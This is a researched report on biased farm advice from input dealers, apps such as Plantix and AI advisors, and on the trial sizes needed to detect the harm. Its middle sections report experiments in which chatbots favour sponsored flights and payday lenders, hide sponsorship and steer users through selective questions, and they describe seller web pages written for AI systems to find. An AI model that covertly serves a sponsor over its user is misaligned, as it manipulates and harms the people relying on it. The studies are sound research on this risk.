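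But the choice of adviser can also bias the results the other way. Zilberman, Sunding and colleagues, in *Who Makes Pesticide Use Decisions*, interviewed people in California's produce industry and found that growers of high-value crops often hired independent specialists. Growers with more to lose have good reason to spray more. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer adjusted for the crop, but not for each field's value or how many pests it had, so independent advisers may have had the more difficult fields.

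The studies also measured different things. The Swiss and Danish results are about methods and doses, while the main California result is about the total amount of pesticide. Results within California also depend on what was measured. Brodt and colleagues found no difference in insecticide spraying, but clients of independent advisers reported more complex ways of monitoring pests. *A Survey of California Pest Control Advisors*, based on 114 completed questionnaires, found that clients of company-linked advisers were less likely to be using or trying methods such as biological sprays and spot treatments.

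A sales interest may affect which solution an adviser recommends without changing the total amount of pesticide much. A seller can also profit by persuading a farmer to switch brands at the same dose. The California study did not test whether advisers favoured their own employer's brands, so it could detect this only if the favoured brands differed in something it measured, such as patent status.

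California also has conditions that may keep sales advisers honest. Advisers there usually need a science degree, and they must pass exams and complete 40 hours of further training every two years. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer's industry contacts stressed that advisers depend on long relationships with their clients and earn more by attracting new farms than by selling more to each one. They added that farmers know about the commissions and sometimes reject a recommendation. Their account is plausible, but it comes largely from people who make a living from the current system.

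Some separate evidence suggests that well-informed growers use less pesticide. A 1993 survey of California tomato growers, described by Zilberman and colleagues, found that farms used less pesticide when the growers had more say in the decision. These growers also tended to be better educated and to know more about pests. Zilberman and colleagues' own interviews suggest one reason is that advisers usually recommend the dose on the label, while experienced farmers are more willing to go below it. The label dose reliably kills the pest but may cost more than the extra control is worth.

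### A small farmer who owes money to the shop

Most of these protections are weaker for a small farmer in a poor country. Tambo, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The role of agro-input dealer certification in promoting sustainable pest control*, surveyed 557 input dealers across Uganda. Almost half lacked the certification legally required to sell pesticides, and 15% said they had received no pesticide-related training. Public extension reaches only about 22% of the country's farmers, so many have no independent adviser to check the dealer's advice against.

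The shops' stock also limits the advice. Tambo and colleagues found that 98% of shops sold at least one high-risk pesticide, but only 16% sold a biopesticide, a product made from plants, microbes or other living organisms. Even an honest dealer in most of these shops could not sell a farmer the lower-risk option, and most dealers could not correctly describe a biopesticide. Certified dealers were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to stock biopesticides, although dealers who get certified may differ from the rest in other ways.

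Ugandan farmers may have more choice of shops than expected, since the nearest competitor was only 230 metres away on average. But neighbouring shops with the same stock and the same gaps in training are likely to give similar advice, and a farmer who needs credit may not be able to switch. Small farms also have less bargaining power. In California, Zilberman and colleagues found that small farms that bought pesticides through a dealer, sometimes on the dealer's credit, were more likely to use the dealer's adviser, while larger farms used independent advisers or their own staff.

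Credit changes the dealer's incentives too. Zilberman and colleagues heard in many interviews that California banks inspected farmers' pest control plans and set a minimum amount to spend, because they feared that a crop failure would leave a loan unpaid. A dealer who lends has the same fear and also profits from the sale, while the borrower pays for the extra spray that protects the loan. But lending also limits overselling somewhat, because customers who buy too many useless products on credit may be unable to repay.

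This arrangement is more common in some places than others. In Myanmar, nearly half of farmers buy inputs on credit from retailers, typically at 2% interest a month, and nearly half get advice from their main retailer. Larger farmers there are more likely than smaller ones to use both the credit and the advice. Farmers tend to trust retailers less than other sources, which suggests that many are aware of the conflict of interest. Even so, farmers who owe a retailer money may find it hard to ignore the retailer's recommendations.

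There is little direct evidence from South Asia or Africa on whether sellers recommend more than independent advisers do. The Ugandan survey describes what dealers know and stock, but not what they tell each customer. Researchers posing as customers in Uganda have come closer to measuring this. *Market failures, factor allocation and input use in Chinese agriculture* (Chen, 2021) identifies sellers as a major cause of persistent fertilizer overuse in China. The California result doesn't contradict this, since its data did not include fertilizer and the farmers there were in a much stronger position.

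A farmer who depends on one untrained lender for both inputs and advice is probably more likely to get biased advice than a large California grower, but nobody has a good estimate of how large that bias is. It would be a mistake to apply either the doubled spending of the 1970s or the near-zero difference of the 2010s to a village in Bihar.

### When the seller's interest helps

A sales interest can also bring good advice to more people. In Beijing, plant doctors with business links diagnosed problems just as accurately as the others and served more individual growers. They wrote an average of 292 prescriptions each a year, compared with 182 for the others. For a farmer who would otherwise get no advice, slightly biased advice from a shop may be a clear improvement.

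Gary Alex, a former manager at the US government's aid agency, argues in *Understanding the Complicated Role of Input Suppliers in Agricultural Extension* that suppliers will keep advising farmers because it is in their interest. Alex admits to some bias, having once helped sell seed and livestock supplies for the family business.

The best evidence for the benefits comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Odisha by Manzoor Dar and colleagues. They wanted to spread Swarna-Sub1, a rice variety that can survive under water for about two weeks and yields about as well as the ordinary variety in a normal year. In some areas, they gave information about the variety to private input dealers. In the comparison areas, the public extension service informed selected farmers directly, as usual.

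Adoption of the seed variety was more than 50% higher where the information had gone to dealers. That increase is relative, and most farmers still didn't grow the variety. The informed dealers did more to stock the seed and tell customers about it, and adoption rose among the farmers most likely to benefit. The dealers could make money from the variety, so they had a reason to keep talking about it after the researchers left.

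This worked because the best advice for the farmer was to buy something the dealer could sell. The trial did not test what dealers recommend when a farmer would do better to buy nothing. If the rice plants of the grower in Bihar have yellow leaves because of standing water, a dealer makes no money by telling her to drain the field.

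## How could a seller gain influence over an AI advisor?

The organisations that fund an AI advisor, supply its documents or run it may profit when a farmer buys a pesticide, and each of them can affect its advice. They can deliberately favour a product, but an ordinary business choice can also bias the advice unintentionally.

| Point of entry | Does it need intent? | What trace does it leave? |
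|---|---|---|
| Funding | No | Contracts, accounts and ownership records |
| Documents | No | The list of documents, if the deployer keeps old versions |
| Product catalogue | No | The catalogue itself; the answers don't show what is missing |
| Ranking | No, if software learns it from sales | Ranking code and stored scores |
| Sponsored answers | Yes, the deployer's | The model's standing instructions and the sponsor's contract |
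| Choice of questions | No | The conversation log, though each question can look normal |
| Web content | Yes, the seller's, but the deployer may not know | The web page, if the system records what it read |
| Farmer's details passed to a dealer | No | A message log, but no record of what the dealer then says |

Direct evidence from farming is scarce. The main experiments on sponsored answers used flights, loans and books, and the best-proven case comes from medicine.

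### Who pays: the case of Plantix

Small farmers can rarely pay for advice, so somebody else has to. Simone Strey, a co-founder of the crop-diagnosis app Plantix, told the technology news site Sifted that farmers "have no money" and that the company would have to find it elsewhere. *This app set out to fight pesticides* (2024), an investigation by the Food & Environment Reporting Network with the magazine WIRED, describes where the company looked for money.

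Plantix launched in Germany in 2015. A farmer photographs a sick plant, and the app returns a diagnosis and suggests treatments. The founders hoped to reduce pesticide use and at first promoted preventive measures such as garlic tea and pest-eating wasps. They then realised that people opened the app only when they already had a problem. Until about 2018, the app named only a pesticide's active ingredient, the chemical that makes it effective, which several brands may contain. The farmer had to ask a retailer or an extension agent which product to buy and how much to use.

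Plantix's investors wanted revenue. The company considered selling its data, but every buyer wanted a different part of it. It then planned a marketplace called Plantix Partner. After a diagnosis, the app would recommend a particular brand of pesticide and direct the farmer to a nearby shop that stocked it. By 2020, Plantix was buying pesticides and fertilizers in bulk from producers such as Bayer, BASF and Syngenta and reselling them to shops. Helm AG, a German chemical company that sells pesticides, invested in Plantix and then bought it in 2023.

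One decision shows how advice can drift towards sales without anyone planning to mislead farmers. Alfonso Mateo Penas, who left in 2019, was then the only plant pathologist on staff. He wanted the app to ask about the weather and planting dates and to request photos of other plants in the field, because different diseases can look alike. The founders rejected this because it would take too long to build and might drive away impatient farmers. The extra questions would sometimes have shown that a farmer didn't need the product, so leaving them out probably favoured sales, even though the founders gave other reasons.

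Strey told FERN that Plantix follows integrated pest management, which uses chemicals only when necessary, and that she would gladly recommend a strong chemical if it saved a smallholder's crop. The company also points to a 2021 survey of 416 farmers, sponsored by one of its investors, in which 20% reported higher production and 17% reported higher income. FERN's investigation shows that Plantix's incentives changed, but it didn't measure whether farmers received worse recommendations or bought more pesticide as a result.

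Sources disagree about how Plantix earns money. FAO's *Plantix Crop Doctor*, an entry in a United Nations directory of farm technology, states that the company takes no commission on pesticide sales and earns its income by providing image recognition to other companies. Strey told FERN, "We buy something, we store it in our warehouse, we sell it again." Both statements could be literally true, because a wholesaler earns the difference between two prices rather than a commission. But a wholesaler still earns more by selling more, so Plantix would have a conflict of interest even without commissions. The FAO entry also repeats the survey's 20% and 17% figures, so its statement about commission may have come from the company too.

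Plantix's current financial interest in product sales is unclear. Its undated company page, *Our Story*, advertises more than 40 brands, 1,000 products and 100,000 retailers but doesn't explain what Plantix earns on a sale. The page's user figures match those FERN published in October 2024, so it may be out of date. GSMA's *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, an article by the mobile phone industry's association that draws on the company's account, doesn't mention the pesticide business. It attributes the app's recommendations to research by ICRISAT, an international crop research institute. That would be reassuring about the choice of active ingredient, but an app can follow independent research on the ingredient and still recommend a brand its own company sells.

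### Which documents and products the advisor can see

A seller can influence an AI advisor by supplying useful documents for its library. Pesticide companies have good reason to publish clear leaflets with photos, doses and the names farmers use for each pest. A deployer with little money may welcome these leaflets, since a public institute might offer only a long scanned manual. When a farmer asks about a pest, the leaflet is likely to rank highly in the advisor's search results because its wording resembles the question. Even if every sentence in the leaflets is true, an advisor whose library holds 40 product leaflets and two pages on natural enemies will usually steer farmers towards a product.

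The catalogue can have a stronger effect because it limits what the advisor can recommend. Li and colleagues explain that Pezego-HITL, the system for Ghanaian farmers, checks its drafts against registered active ingredients. A shop's app might instead check them against its own stock. If five companies sell the same ingredient and the shop carries only the most expensive brand, the app will recommend that brand even if its software treats every listed product equally. The farmer gets a registered product that works, but can't tell from the conversation that a cheaper one existed.

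A catalogue also leaves out options that require no purchase. An app that must end each conversation by recommending a product could not tell the rice grower in Bihar to drain her field.

### A ranking that looks fair one answer at a time

Suppose an advisor has several suitable products and has to choose which to recommend first. It could use this score:

score = fit + λ × margin

Fit measures, from 0 to 1, how well the product suits the farmer's problem. Margin is the seller's profit as a share of the price, and λ (lambda) sets how much margin counts. When λ = 0, margin doesn't count.

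| Product | Fit | Margin | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Product A suits the farmer slightly better, but at λ = 0.2 the advisor recommends B. The recommendation switches from A to B once λ exceeds about 0.13, which is the difference in fit (0.02) divided by the difference in margin (0.15).

An agronomist who checked this recommendation would find little to object to. Product B may be registered for the crop and come with the right dose, and few experts could justify a difference as small as 0.78 versus 0.80. Because no single answer of this kind would look like a mistake, the bias becomes visible only across many questions. Suppose that A's advantage in fit varies evenly from −0.10 to +0.10, depending on the farm. Ranking by fit alone would put each product first half the time. At λ = 0.2, B's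 higher margin is worth an extra 0.03, so B ranks first whenever its fit is less than 0.03 below A's, which is 65% of the time. In 1,000 conversations, 150 farmers would be told to buy B instead of A.

The loss in fit is small for each farmer, but the price may matter more. If both products cost the seller the same, a 20% margin makes B about 19% more expensive than the product with a 5% margin. A fit score that ignores price would not include this difference.

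If engineers train the ranking software to maximise revenue, it can learn to favour high-margin products even if nobody types λ into a formula. The engineers may never have seen a rule that mentions profit, and an investigator would then find none in the code.

Language models can also favour products for reasons unrelated to the deployer's income. *LLM Biases* (2026) discusses how the way AI recommenders work can lead them to favour items because of their position in a list or because they are already popular. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) links models' preferences for certain financial products to their training data, and warns that the preference could reinforce itself as recommended firms attract more money and attention. An old pesticide brand that appears on thousands of web pages might have the same advantage over a cheaper product with the same active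 ingredient. This would be a systematic error that benefits a seller, even if the seller did nothing to cause it.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Advertising has already reached general chatbots. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad beside an answer is separate from it, but a deployer can also tell the model to favour a sponsor within the answer.

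Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models with such an instruction. Each model played a travel assistant and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsoring airline's flight cost about twice as much as the other. The instruction encouraged the model to favour sponsors but didn't require it to.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). But this offers poor farmers limited reassurance, because in a variant where the customer could afford neither ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one in about 31% of trials.

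In another test, the models often suggested a sponsor's flight even though the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so checking each fact in an answer would not have exposed the bias. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

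Instructing models to consider only the customer's interests did not reliably make them favour the customer. Most models did shift that way, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini shifted towards the sponsor, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently, so a deployer would need to test the exact model and instructions it uses.

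The most worrying result involved payday loans, which are short-term, expensive and likely to hurt the customer. Wu and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice. Every model recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in 1% or less. The gap suggests that a deployer's choice of model can greatly affect the advice users get.

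Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download, the kind that a farm service with a small budget might use. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. In the loan test, their answers promoted payday lending 96% of the time. That figure comes from a keyword search, which also counted answers that mentioned the lenders only to warn against them. Maier and colleagues read 30 answers and estimated this overcount at below 2%. Even if none of the 30 was miscounted, a sample that small can rule out only error rates above about 10%, by the rule of three. A rate of 86% would still be alarming.

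They also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models' average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. This defence helps a user who suspects a bias and can read a table on a screen. A farmer on a voice line would find it harder to use, and the table can't include products that are missing from the catalogue.

These tests measured what models recommend, but people might ignore a biased recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

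| How participants saw the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| A chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| A chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| A chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Moving the books up the list had little effect, but persuasion by the chatbot had a large effect, which labels reduced only slightly. Only 22% of the people who used the ordinary persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, compared with 15% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim.

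Choosing a season's pesticides is a much bigger decision than choosing a book, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. Farmers with money at stake might be harder to persuade. But a farmer who asks about an unfamiliar pest often has no independent way to judge the answer, while most readers can tell whether a novel appeals to them.

### Steering the farmer with a question or a web page

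An advisor can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers choosing between two products. One AI model asked the shopper a question about their preferences. A separate model then recommended a product without knowing which one had a sponsor.

With neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). Li then told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's. The share rose to 70%, and the change made 12 shoppers worse off and none better off. An AI judge read 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. To detect the problem, it had to check separately whether the question covered both products' strengths.

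A milder instruction had no effect. It told the model that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but that the model should remain helpful. This doesn't contradict the flight experiment, because Li allowed the sponsor to affect only the question. The test was small and artificial, so it shows that sellers can gain influence this way, but not how often companies do so.

Similarly, an advisor could ask the rice grower in Bihar whether the yellowing began on old or new leaves, which helps to choose between a nitrogen and a zinc product, but never ask whether the field is under water. She could answer truthfully and still end up with a fertilizer she didn't need.

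Some companies have begun to sell influence over the questions they suggest to users. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) reports that the AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions. Most popular search engines have policies against letting advertising income shape the searches they suggest.

A seller can also try to influence an advisor without contacting its deployer, by publishing web pages for AI systems to find. The test materials in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in AI recommendations, show what such text could look like. For a skincare product, the mildest version adds that dermatologists had some input. The strongest adds a university partnership, a journal article, an award and a 97% recommendation rate from dermatologists. A pesticide seller could make similar claims about agronomists and field trials.

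This route matters most for general chatbots that search the open web. The company behind the chatbot in Chuzhou, for example, had to search for the page behind its sesame recipe. Nobody has suggested that a seller planted that recipe, but a company that cannot identify the page behind an answer cannot rule out that a seller wrote the page. A curated library closes this route, but the deployer must then be careful about whose documents it accepts.

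### Passing the farmer's details to a dealer

An AI advisor can help a seller by telling a dealer which farmers have a problem, even if it recommends nothing. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a pilot with this kind of link in Kenya on its project page *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*. A WhatsApp chatbot answers questions about planting, pests, seed varieties and fertilizer types and rates. The same system sends notifications and activity summaries to coordinate farmers with "agripreneurs", local agents who deliver inputs, give advice and help farmers sell their crops. The researchers' partners are Kenya's Cereal Growers Association and OCP Kenya, part of a Moroccan fertilizer group.

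The link could be very useful, because an agent who learns that 20 farmers want the same seed can bring it to the village before planting starts. But the agent also learns who is worried about their crop and may be ready to buy. A fertilizer company is also helping to provide a service that advises on how much fertilizer to use. In the trials in Busia, also in Kenya, half a teaspoon of fertilizer per planting hole was profitable on average, while the officially recommended full teaspoon lost money. A supplier would sell twice as much fertilizer at the higher dose.

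This is a reason to check whether the chatbot recommends lower doses and competitors' products when they suit the farmer better, how the agents earn their money, and whether a farmer can ask a question without an agent hearing about it. It isn't evidence that the advice is biased.

The study could test part of this. The pilot runs from February 2026 to January 2027 and randomly assigns agents to carry on as usual or to use the chatbot with the coordination messages. The full trial will add a third group that gets the chatbot's advice without the messages. If farmers in the group with messages buy more fertilizer than those with advice alone but earn no more, the messages will have helped the seller more than the farmer. The comparison can't reveal bias in the advice, because both groups will get the same advice.

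### Practice Fusion: paid influence that a company admitted

The clearest proof that a seller can buy influence over decision software comes from American medicine. Tens of thousands of doctors' offices used Practice Fusion's software for patient records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Doctors got it free, and the company earned money from advertising, according to Prictor's *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (2022). Like Plantix, Practice Fusion had to get its income from someone other than its users.

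Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, asked an opioid manufacturer, later identified as Purdue Pharma, for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more long-acting opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion admitted this in January 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. It agreed to pay a total of $145 million, which also settled claims that it had obtained certification for its software by deception. The settlement also covered unproven allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts.

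According to *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025), the alert first prompted the doctor to record a pain score and then to go through a standard questionnaire about the patient's pain. If the scores were high enough, or the doctor diagnosed chronic pain, the software displayed a menu of treatments. Opioids appeared beside other options, whether or not they suited the patient. The seller thus influenced both the questions and the menu, but doctors saw what seemed to be a balanced list rather than a simple instruction to prescribe opioids.

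Li and Zhou studied 5,401 doctors who had adopted the software before the deal, comparing them with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other products. While the alert was active, from 2016 to 2018, Practice Fusion's users made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison group's trend would predict, or less than one extra claim per doctor per year. The software showed the alert about 230 million times, and Prictor reports that it produced tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts, so someone reviewing alerts one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the effect.

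Doctors were not assigned to the software at random, but the main alternative explanations look weak. Prescriptions of short-acting opioids, which the alert did not promote, did not increase significantly. The number of patients receiving long-acting opioids rose while the amount per patient stayed the same, so the increase didn't come mainly from existing patients who needed more of the drug.

Farmers might be easier to influence than these doctors because they usually have less training in the subject, or harder because they pay for the product themselves, whereas federal health programmes paid for most of the opioids.

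The scheme ran for almost three years before Practice Fusion suspended the alert in spring 2019. A government investigation exposed it, though Prictor notes that it is unclear how it first came to light, and that whistle-blowers had started at least two of four similar cases. The settlement required the company to publish documents about the scheme and have an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert.

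The alert's effect continued after it was removed. From 2019 to 2021, the affected doctors made 11.6% more claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison would predict, and the effect persisted among those who had moved and had new patients. Li and Zhou attribute this to habits formed while the alert was running. The lasting effect was significantly smaller in states where the settlement had attracted more public attention. If farmers form habits in the same way, a deployer that finds a sales bias would need to correct the software and tell the farmers who received the advice.

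## Could losses caused by bad advice be seen in farmers' harvests?

Researchers could measure the effect of Practice Fusion's opioid alert because prescriptions generate insurance claims, but small farms produce no comparable records. If an AI advisor reduces its users' harvests by a few per cent each season, detecting the loss requires someone to collect harvest figures from thousands of farms, including some that don't use the advice.

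### Why farmers can't tell, and why users look better off

Suppose two neighbours have identical farms, and one follows advice that cuts the expected yield by 5%. If the standard deviation of yields in the area (how far a farm's yield typically is from the average) is half the average yield, that farmer will have the smaller harvest about 53% of the time, compared with 50% without the bad advice.

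Farmers can also learn the wrong lesson from a harvest. Many in East Africa believe that local fertilizer is counterfeit or adulterated, although several studies have found that nearly all of it is good. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a belief can survive years of use. Harvests are sometimes poor despite good fertilizer, or decent despite bad fertilizer, so farmers can mistake bad luck or bad management for a bad product. Similarly, they could blame an AI advisor for losses caused by drought, or blame drought for losses caused by the advisor recommending the wrong dose.

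Comparing an app's users with non-users doesn't solve this, because the two groups would have had different harvests anyway. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), among rice farmers in Odisha, India, who had not been offered phone advice, those with above-median yields before the study harvested 20% more in the next season than the rest. Suppose that, with the same gap, 70% of an app's users but only 30% of non-users come from the more productive half of farmers. If the app reduces its users' harvests by 5%, they will still harvest about 2% more than non-users.

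The comparison can also make a good advisor look harmful, since farmers may ask for help mainly when their crop is already sick. A randomised trial avoids both problems by choosing at random which farmers get the advice.

### How many farms a trial needs

The effect of bad advice on harvests is probably small. *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?* (Vota, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Robert Beach and colleagues in which digital information raised farmers' incomes by 6% on average, with a confidence interval from 2% to 9%. Five of the ten studies found no significant change. The average gain may be small partly because many farmers don't follow the advice, which would also limit the average damage from bad advice.

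Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose each of two groups has *n* farmers, and yields have a standard deviation of σ. Chance alone makes the gap between the two group averages vary, with a standard error of

standard error = σ√(2/*n*)

To keep false alarms to 5%, researchers count a gap as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measured gap to pass that limit 80% of the time, the true gap δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all:

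δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

If yields vary by 50% of the mean, detecting a 5% loss takes 16 × (50/5)², or 1,600 farmers in each group. Detecting a 2.5% loss takes four times as many. A farmer can't detect losses this small from their own records alone. If one farm's harvests vary by 30% from season to season, its owner would need 576 seasons with the advice and 576 without to detect a 5% loss.

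A trial needs more farmers if researchers assign the app to whole villages. They often do this because a farmer without the app may hear its advice from a neighbour who has it. Farms in one village share rain, soil and pests, so a second farm there adds less information than a farm elsewhere. With *m* farms per village and a correlation of ρ between their yields, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many farmers as one that assigns farmers individually. For five farms per village and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.4 times.

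Low use matters more because if only half the farmers follow the advice, a 5% loss among them becomes a 2.5% loss across the group, and the trial needs four times as many farmers to detect it. Better software doesn't always get more farmers to follow the advice. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) gives the example of a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford.

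| Trial looking for a 5% loss | Farmers per group |
|---|---|
| Farmers assigned one by one, all follow the advice | 1,600 |
| Whole villages assigned, five farms in each | 2,240 |
| Whole villages assigned, half the farmers follow the advice | 8,960 |

### Phone advice for 13,675 rice farmers

Cole and colleagues' trial in Odisha shows what a study of roughly this size can find. It tested Ama Krushi, a free service that sends farmers recorded messages about once a week and lets them record questions for local agronomists. People rather than a language model prepared the advice, but the service, like an AI advisor, reached millions of farmers from one source.

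Precision Development, a non-profit, developed the Ama Krushi advice service with Odisha's government. They kept five of the state's 30 districts out of the early rollout so that researchers could test the service there. Precision Development's *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* notes that the five districts were not chosen at random, though they covered several climate zones. In these districts, the researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers who owned a phone and wanted advice, and offered the service to a random half. They surveyed 5,204 of the farmers and followed all 13,675 by satellite. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, and a third is on its board.

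Most farmers who were offered the service used it, but not intensively. In the first season, 94% listened to at least part of a farming message. The average farmer answered 55% of the calls and spent 28 minutes on the service all season, and only 4% submitted a question.

The table compares farmers who were offered the service with those who were not. The study reports the intervals for profit, and the others are calculated from its published p-values and standard errors.

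| Outcome | Seasons | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare, from surveys | 2021 and 2022 | +1.7% | −0.3% to +3.8% |
| Total rice harvest, from surveys | 2021 and 2022 | +4.1% | +1.0% to +7.3% |
| Chance of losing over half the crop | 2022 | −9.6% | −20% to +0.4% |
| Profit from rice | 2021 | +4.2% | −19% to +28% |
| Yield estimated by satellite, surveyed group | 2021 | +0.5% | 0% to +1.0% |
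| Yield estimated by satellite, all farmers | 2022 | −0.2% | −0.5% to 0% |

The best-supported result is the larger harvest. Harvests rose by more than yield per hectare, partly because farmers with the service reported planting slightly more land, although the difference in land could be due to chance. The service probably helped, but even a survey of thousands of farmers over two seasons couldn't rule out that it had no effect on yield per hectare.

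Profit matters most to the farmer, but the trial could not estimate it precisely. The data were consistent with anything from a 19% fall to a 28% rise. Cole and colleagues had calculated beforehand that measuring profit precisely would require surveying roughly ten times as many farmers. This is a serious gap because advice can raise yields and still lose money, as the official maize package did in Busia.

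### Gains that depended on the weather

Most of the benefit seems to have come in places with bad weather. In 2021, very heavy rain submerged fields in areas where about 30% of the farmers lived. There, farmers with the service harvested 9.4% more than those without it. Elsewhere the difference was about 1%, which could easily be due to chance.

In 2022, part of the study area had too little rain. About 28% of the farmers there who didn't have the service lost more than half their rice. The service cut that risk by 5.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. But it made no measurable difference where a river suddenly flooded. The service had no warning of the flood to pass on, and there may have been little farmers could have done.

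The evidence for these weather effects is weaker than the evidence for the effect on the average harvest. Cole and colleagues hadn't designed the trial to test them, and they made many comparisons, so some were likely to look significant by chance. They describe the drought result as significant at the 1% level after correcting for the number of comparisons, but their table gives a corrected p-value of 0.074, which is significant only at the 10% level. The corrected p-value for the harvest gain after heavy rain is also 0.074.

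If the pattern is real, it makes bad advice harder to find. An advisor that recommends a seed variety vulnerable to drought might look harmless, or even good, until a drought comes. Heavy rain of the kind seen in 2021 affected 21% of Odisha's farmers that year but affects 6% in an average year, so a trial in an ordinary season could have missed most of the effect.

### What the satellites could see

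Satellites can follow every farm in a trial, including those whose owners stop answering surveys. To estimate yields from the images, Cole and colleagues had teams cut and weigh 1,247 crop samples, then trained a computer model to link patterns of greenness to yields.

Its predictions had a typical error of 1,194 kg per hectare, against an average yield of 3,227 kg. Random errors like this partly cancel out over thousands of farms. More seriously, the model's predictions were too close to the average, so they probably understated any real effect. Its training data also included few plots with crop losses, which matter most when looking for harm.

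Another weakness of the second-season result is that the researchers mapped each farmer's main plot before the trial, and farmers may have planted a different part of it by 2022. When Cole and colleagues divided the surveyed harvest by the old plot size, the second-season gain disappeared from the survey data too. The satellite result is therefore weak evidence that the service had stopped working. The images were more useful for checking the surveys, since they showed that farmers who dropped out had similar yields to those who stayed.

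### The first trials of AI advisors

Researchers have registered at least three large trials of AI farm advisors in Africa, but none has posted results.

The Kenyan trial is the most relevant to whether an AI advisor helps or harms. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to follow 3,000 households in 600 villages in Nakuru County. Households in 300 villages get help installing and using FarmerChat, and those in the other 300 don't. In half the villages in each group, households also see a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations. The trial covers two seasons and ends in March 2027. Its main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and farmers' control over decisions, while production and income are secondary.

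The registration doesn't say how small an effect the trial could detect, but the formula gives a rough answer. Assume that yields vary by 50% of the mean, that yields within a village have a correlation of 0.1, and that everyone offered FarmerChat follows its advice. With five households per village, the 1,500 households in each group are worth about 1,070 independent ones:

δ = 50% × √(16/1,070) ≈ 6% of mean yield

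The trial could therefore detect an average loss of about 6%, but would probably miss a loss of 3%. If only half the households follow the advice, their loss would have to be about 12% for the trial to detect it. Yields in Odisha varied by about 62% of the mean before the trial. If yields in Kenya varied that much, the smallest detectable average loss would rise from 6% to nearly 8%. Combining two seasons or adjusting for earlier yields could lower this threshold somewhat.

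The Ethiopian trial, which runs until January 2028, will test FarmerChat in 317 villages with about 2,600 households. Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, compare villages without the tool, villages where extension agents learn to use it, and villages where agents also introduce it to farmers. They calculate that the smallest change in farm revenue they could reliably detect is about 21% of the average. The trial could easily miss a 15% loss of revenue, which would be a disaster for many households. It should be better at showing whether farmers change what they do.

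*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 Nigerian villages. Every household can use an AI chatbot, including those in the control group. The control version recommends a fertilizer package and gives a single estimate of the return, while the others also explain how much the return could vary. The trial can show which version leads to better decisions, but not whether farmers would have been better off without a chatbot, because an error shared by all the versions would affect every group.

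The Kenyan pilot that J-PAL describes is also still under way.

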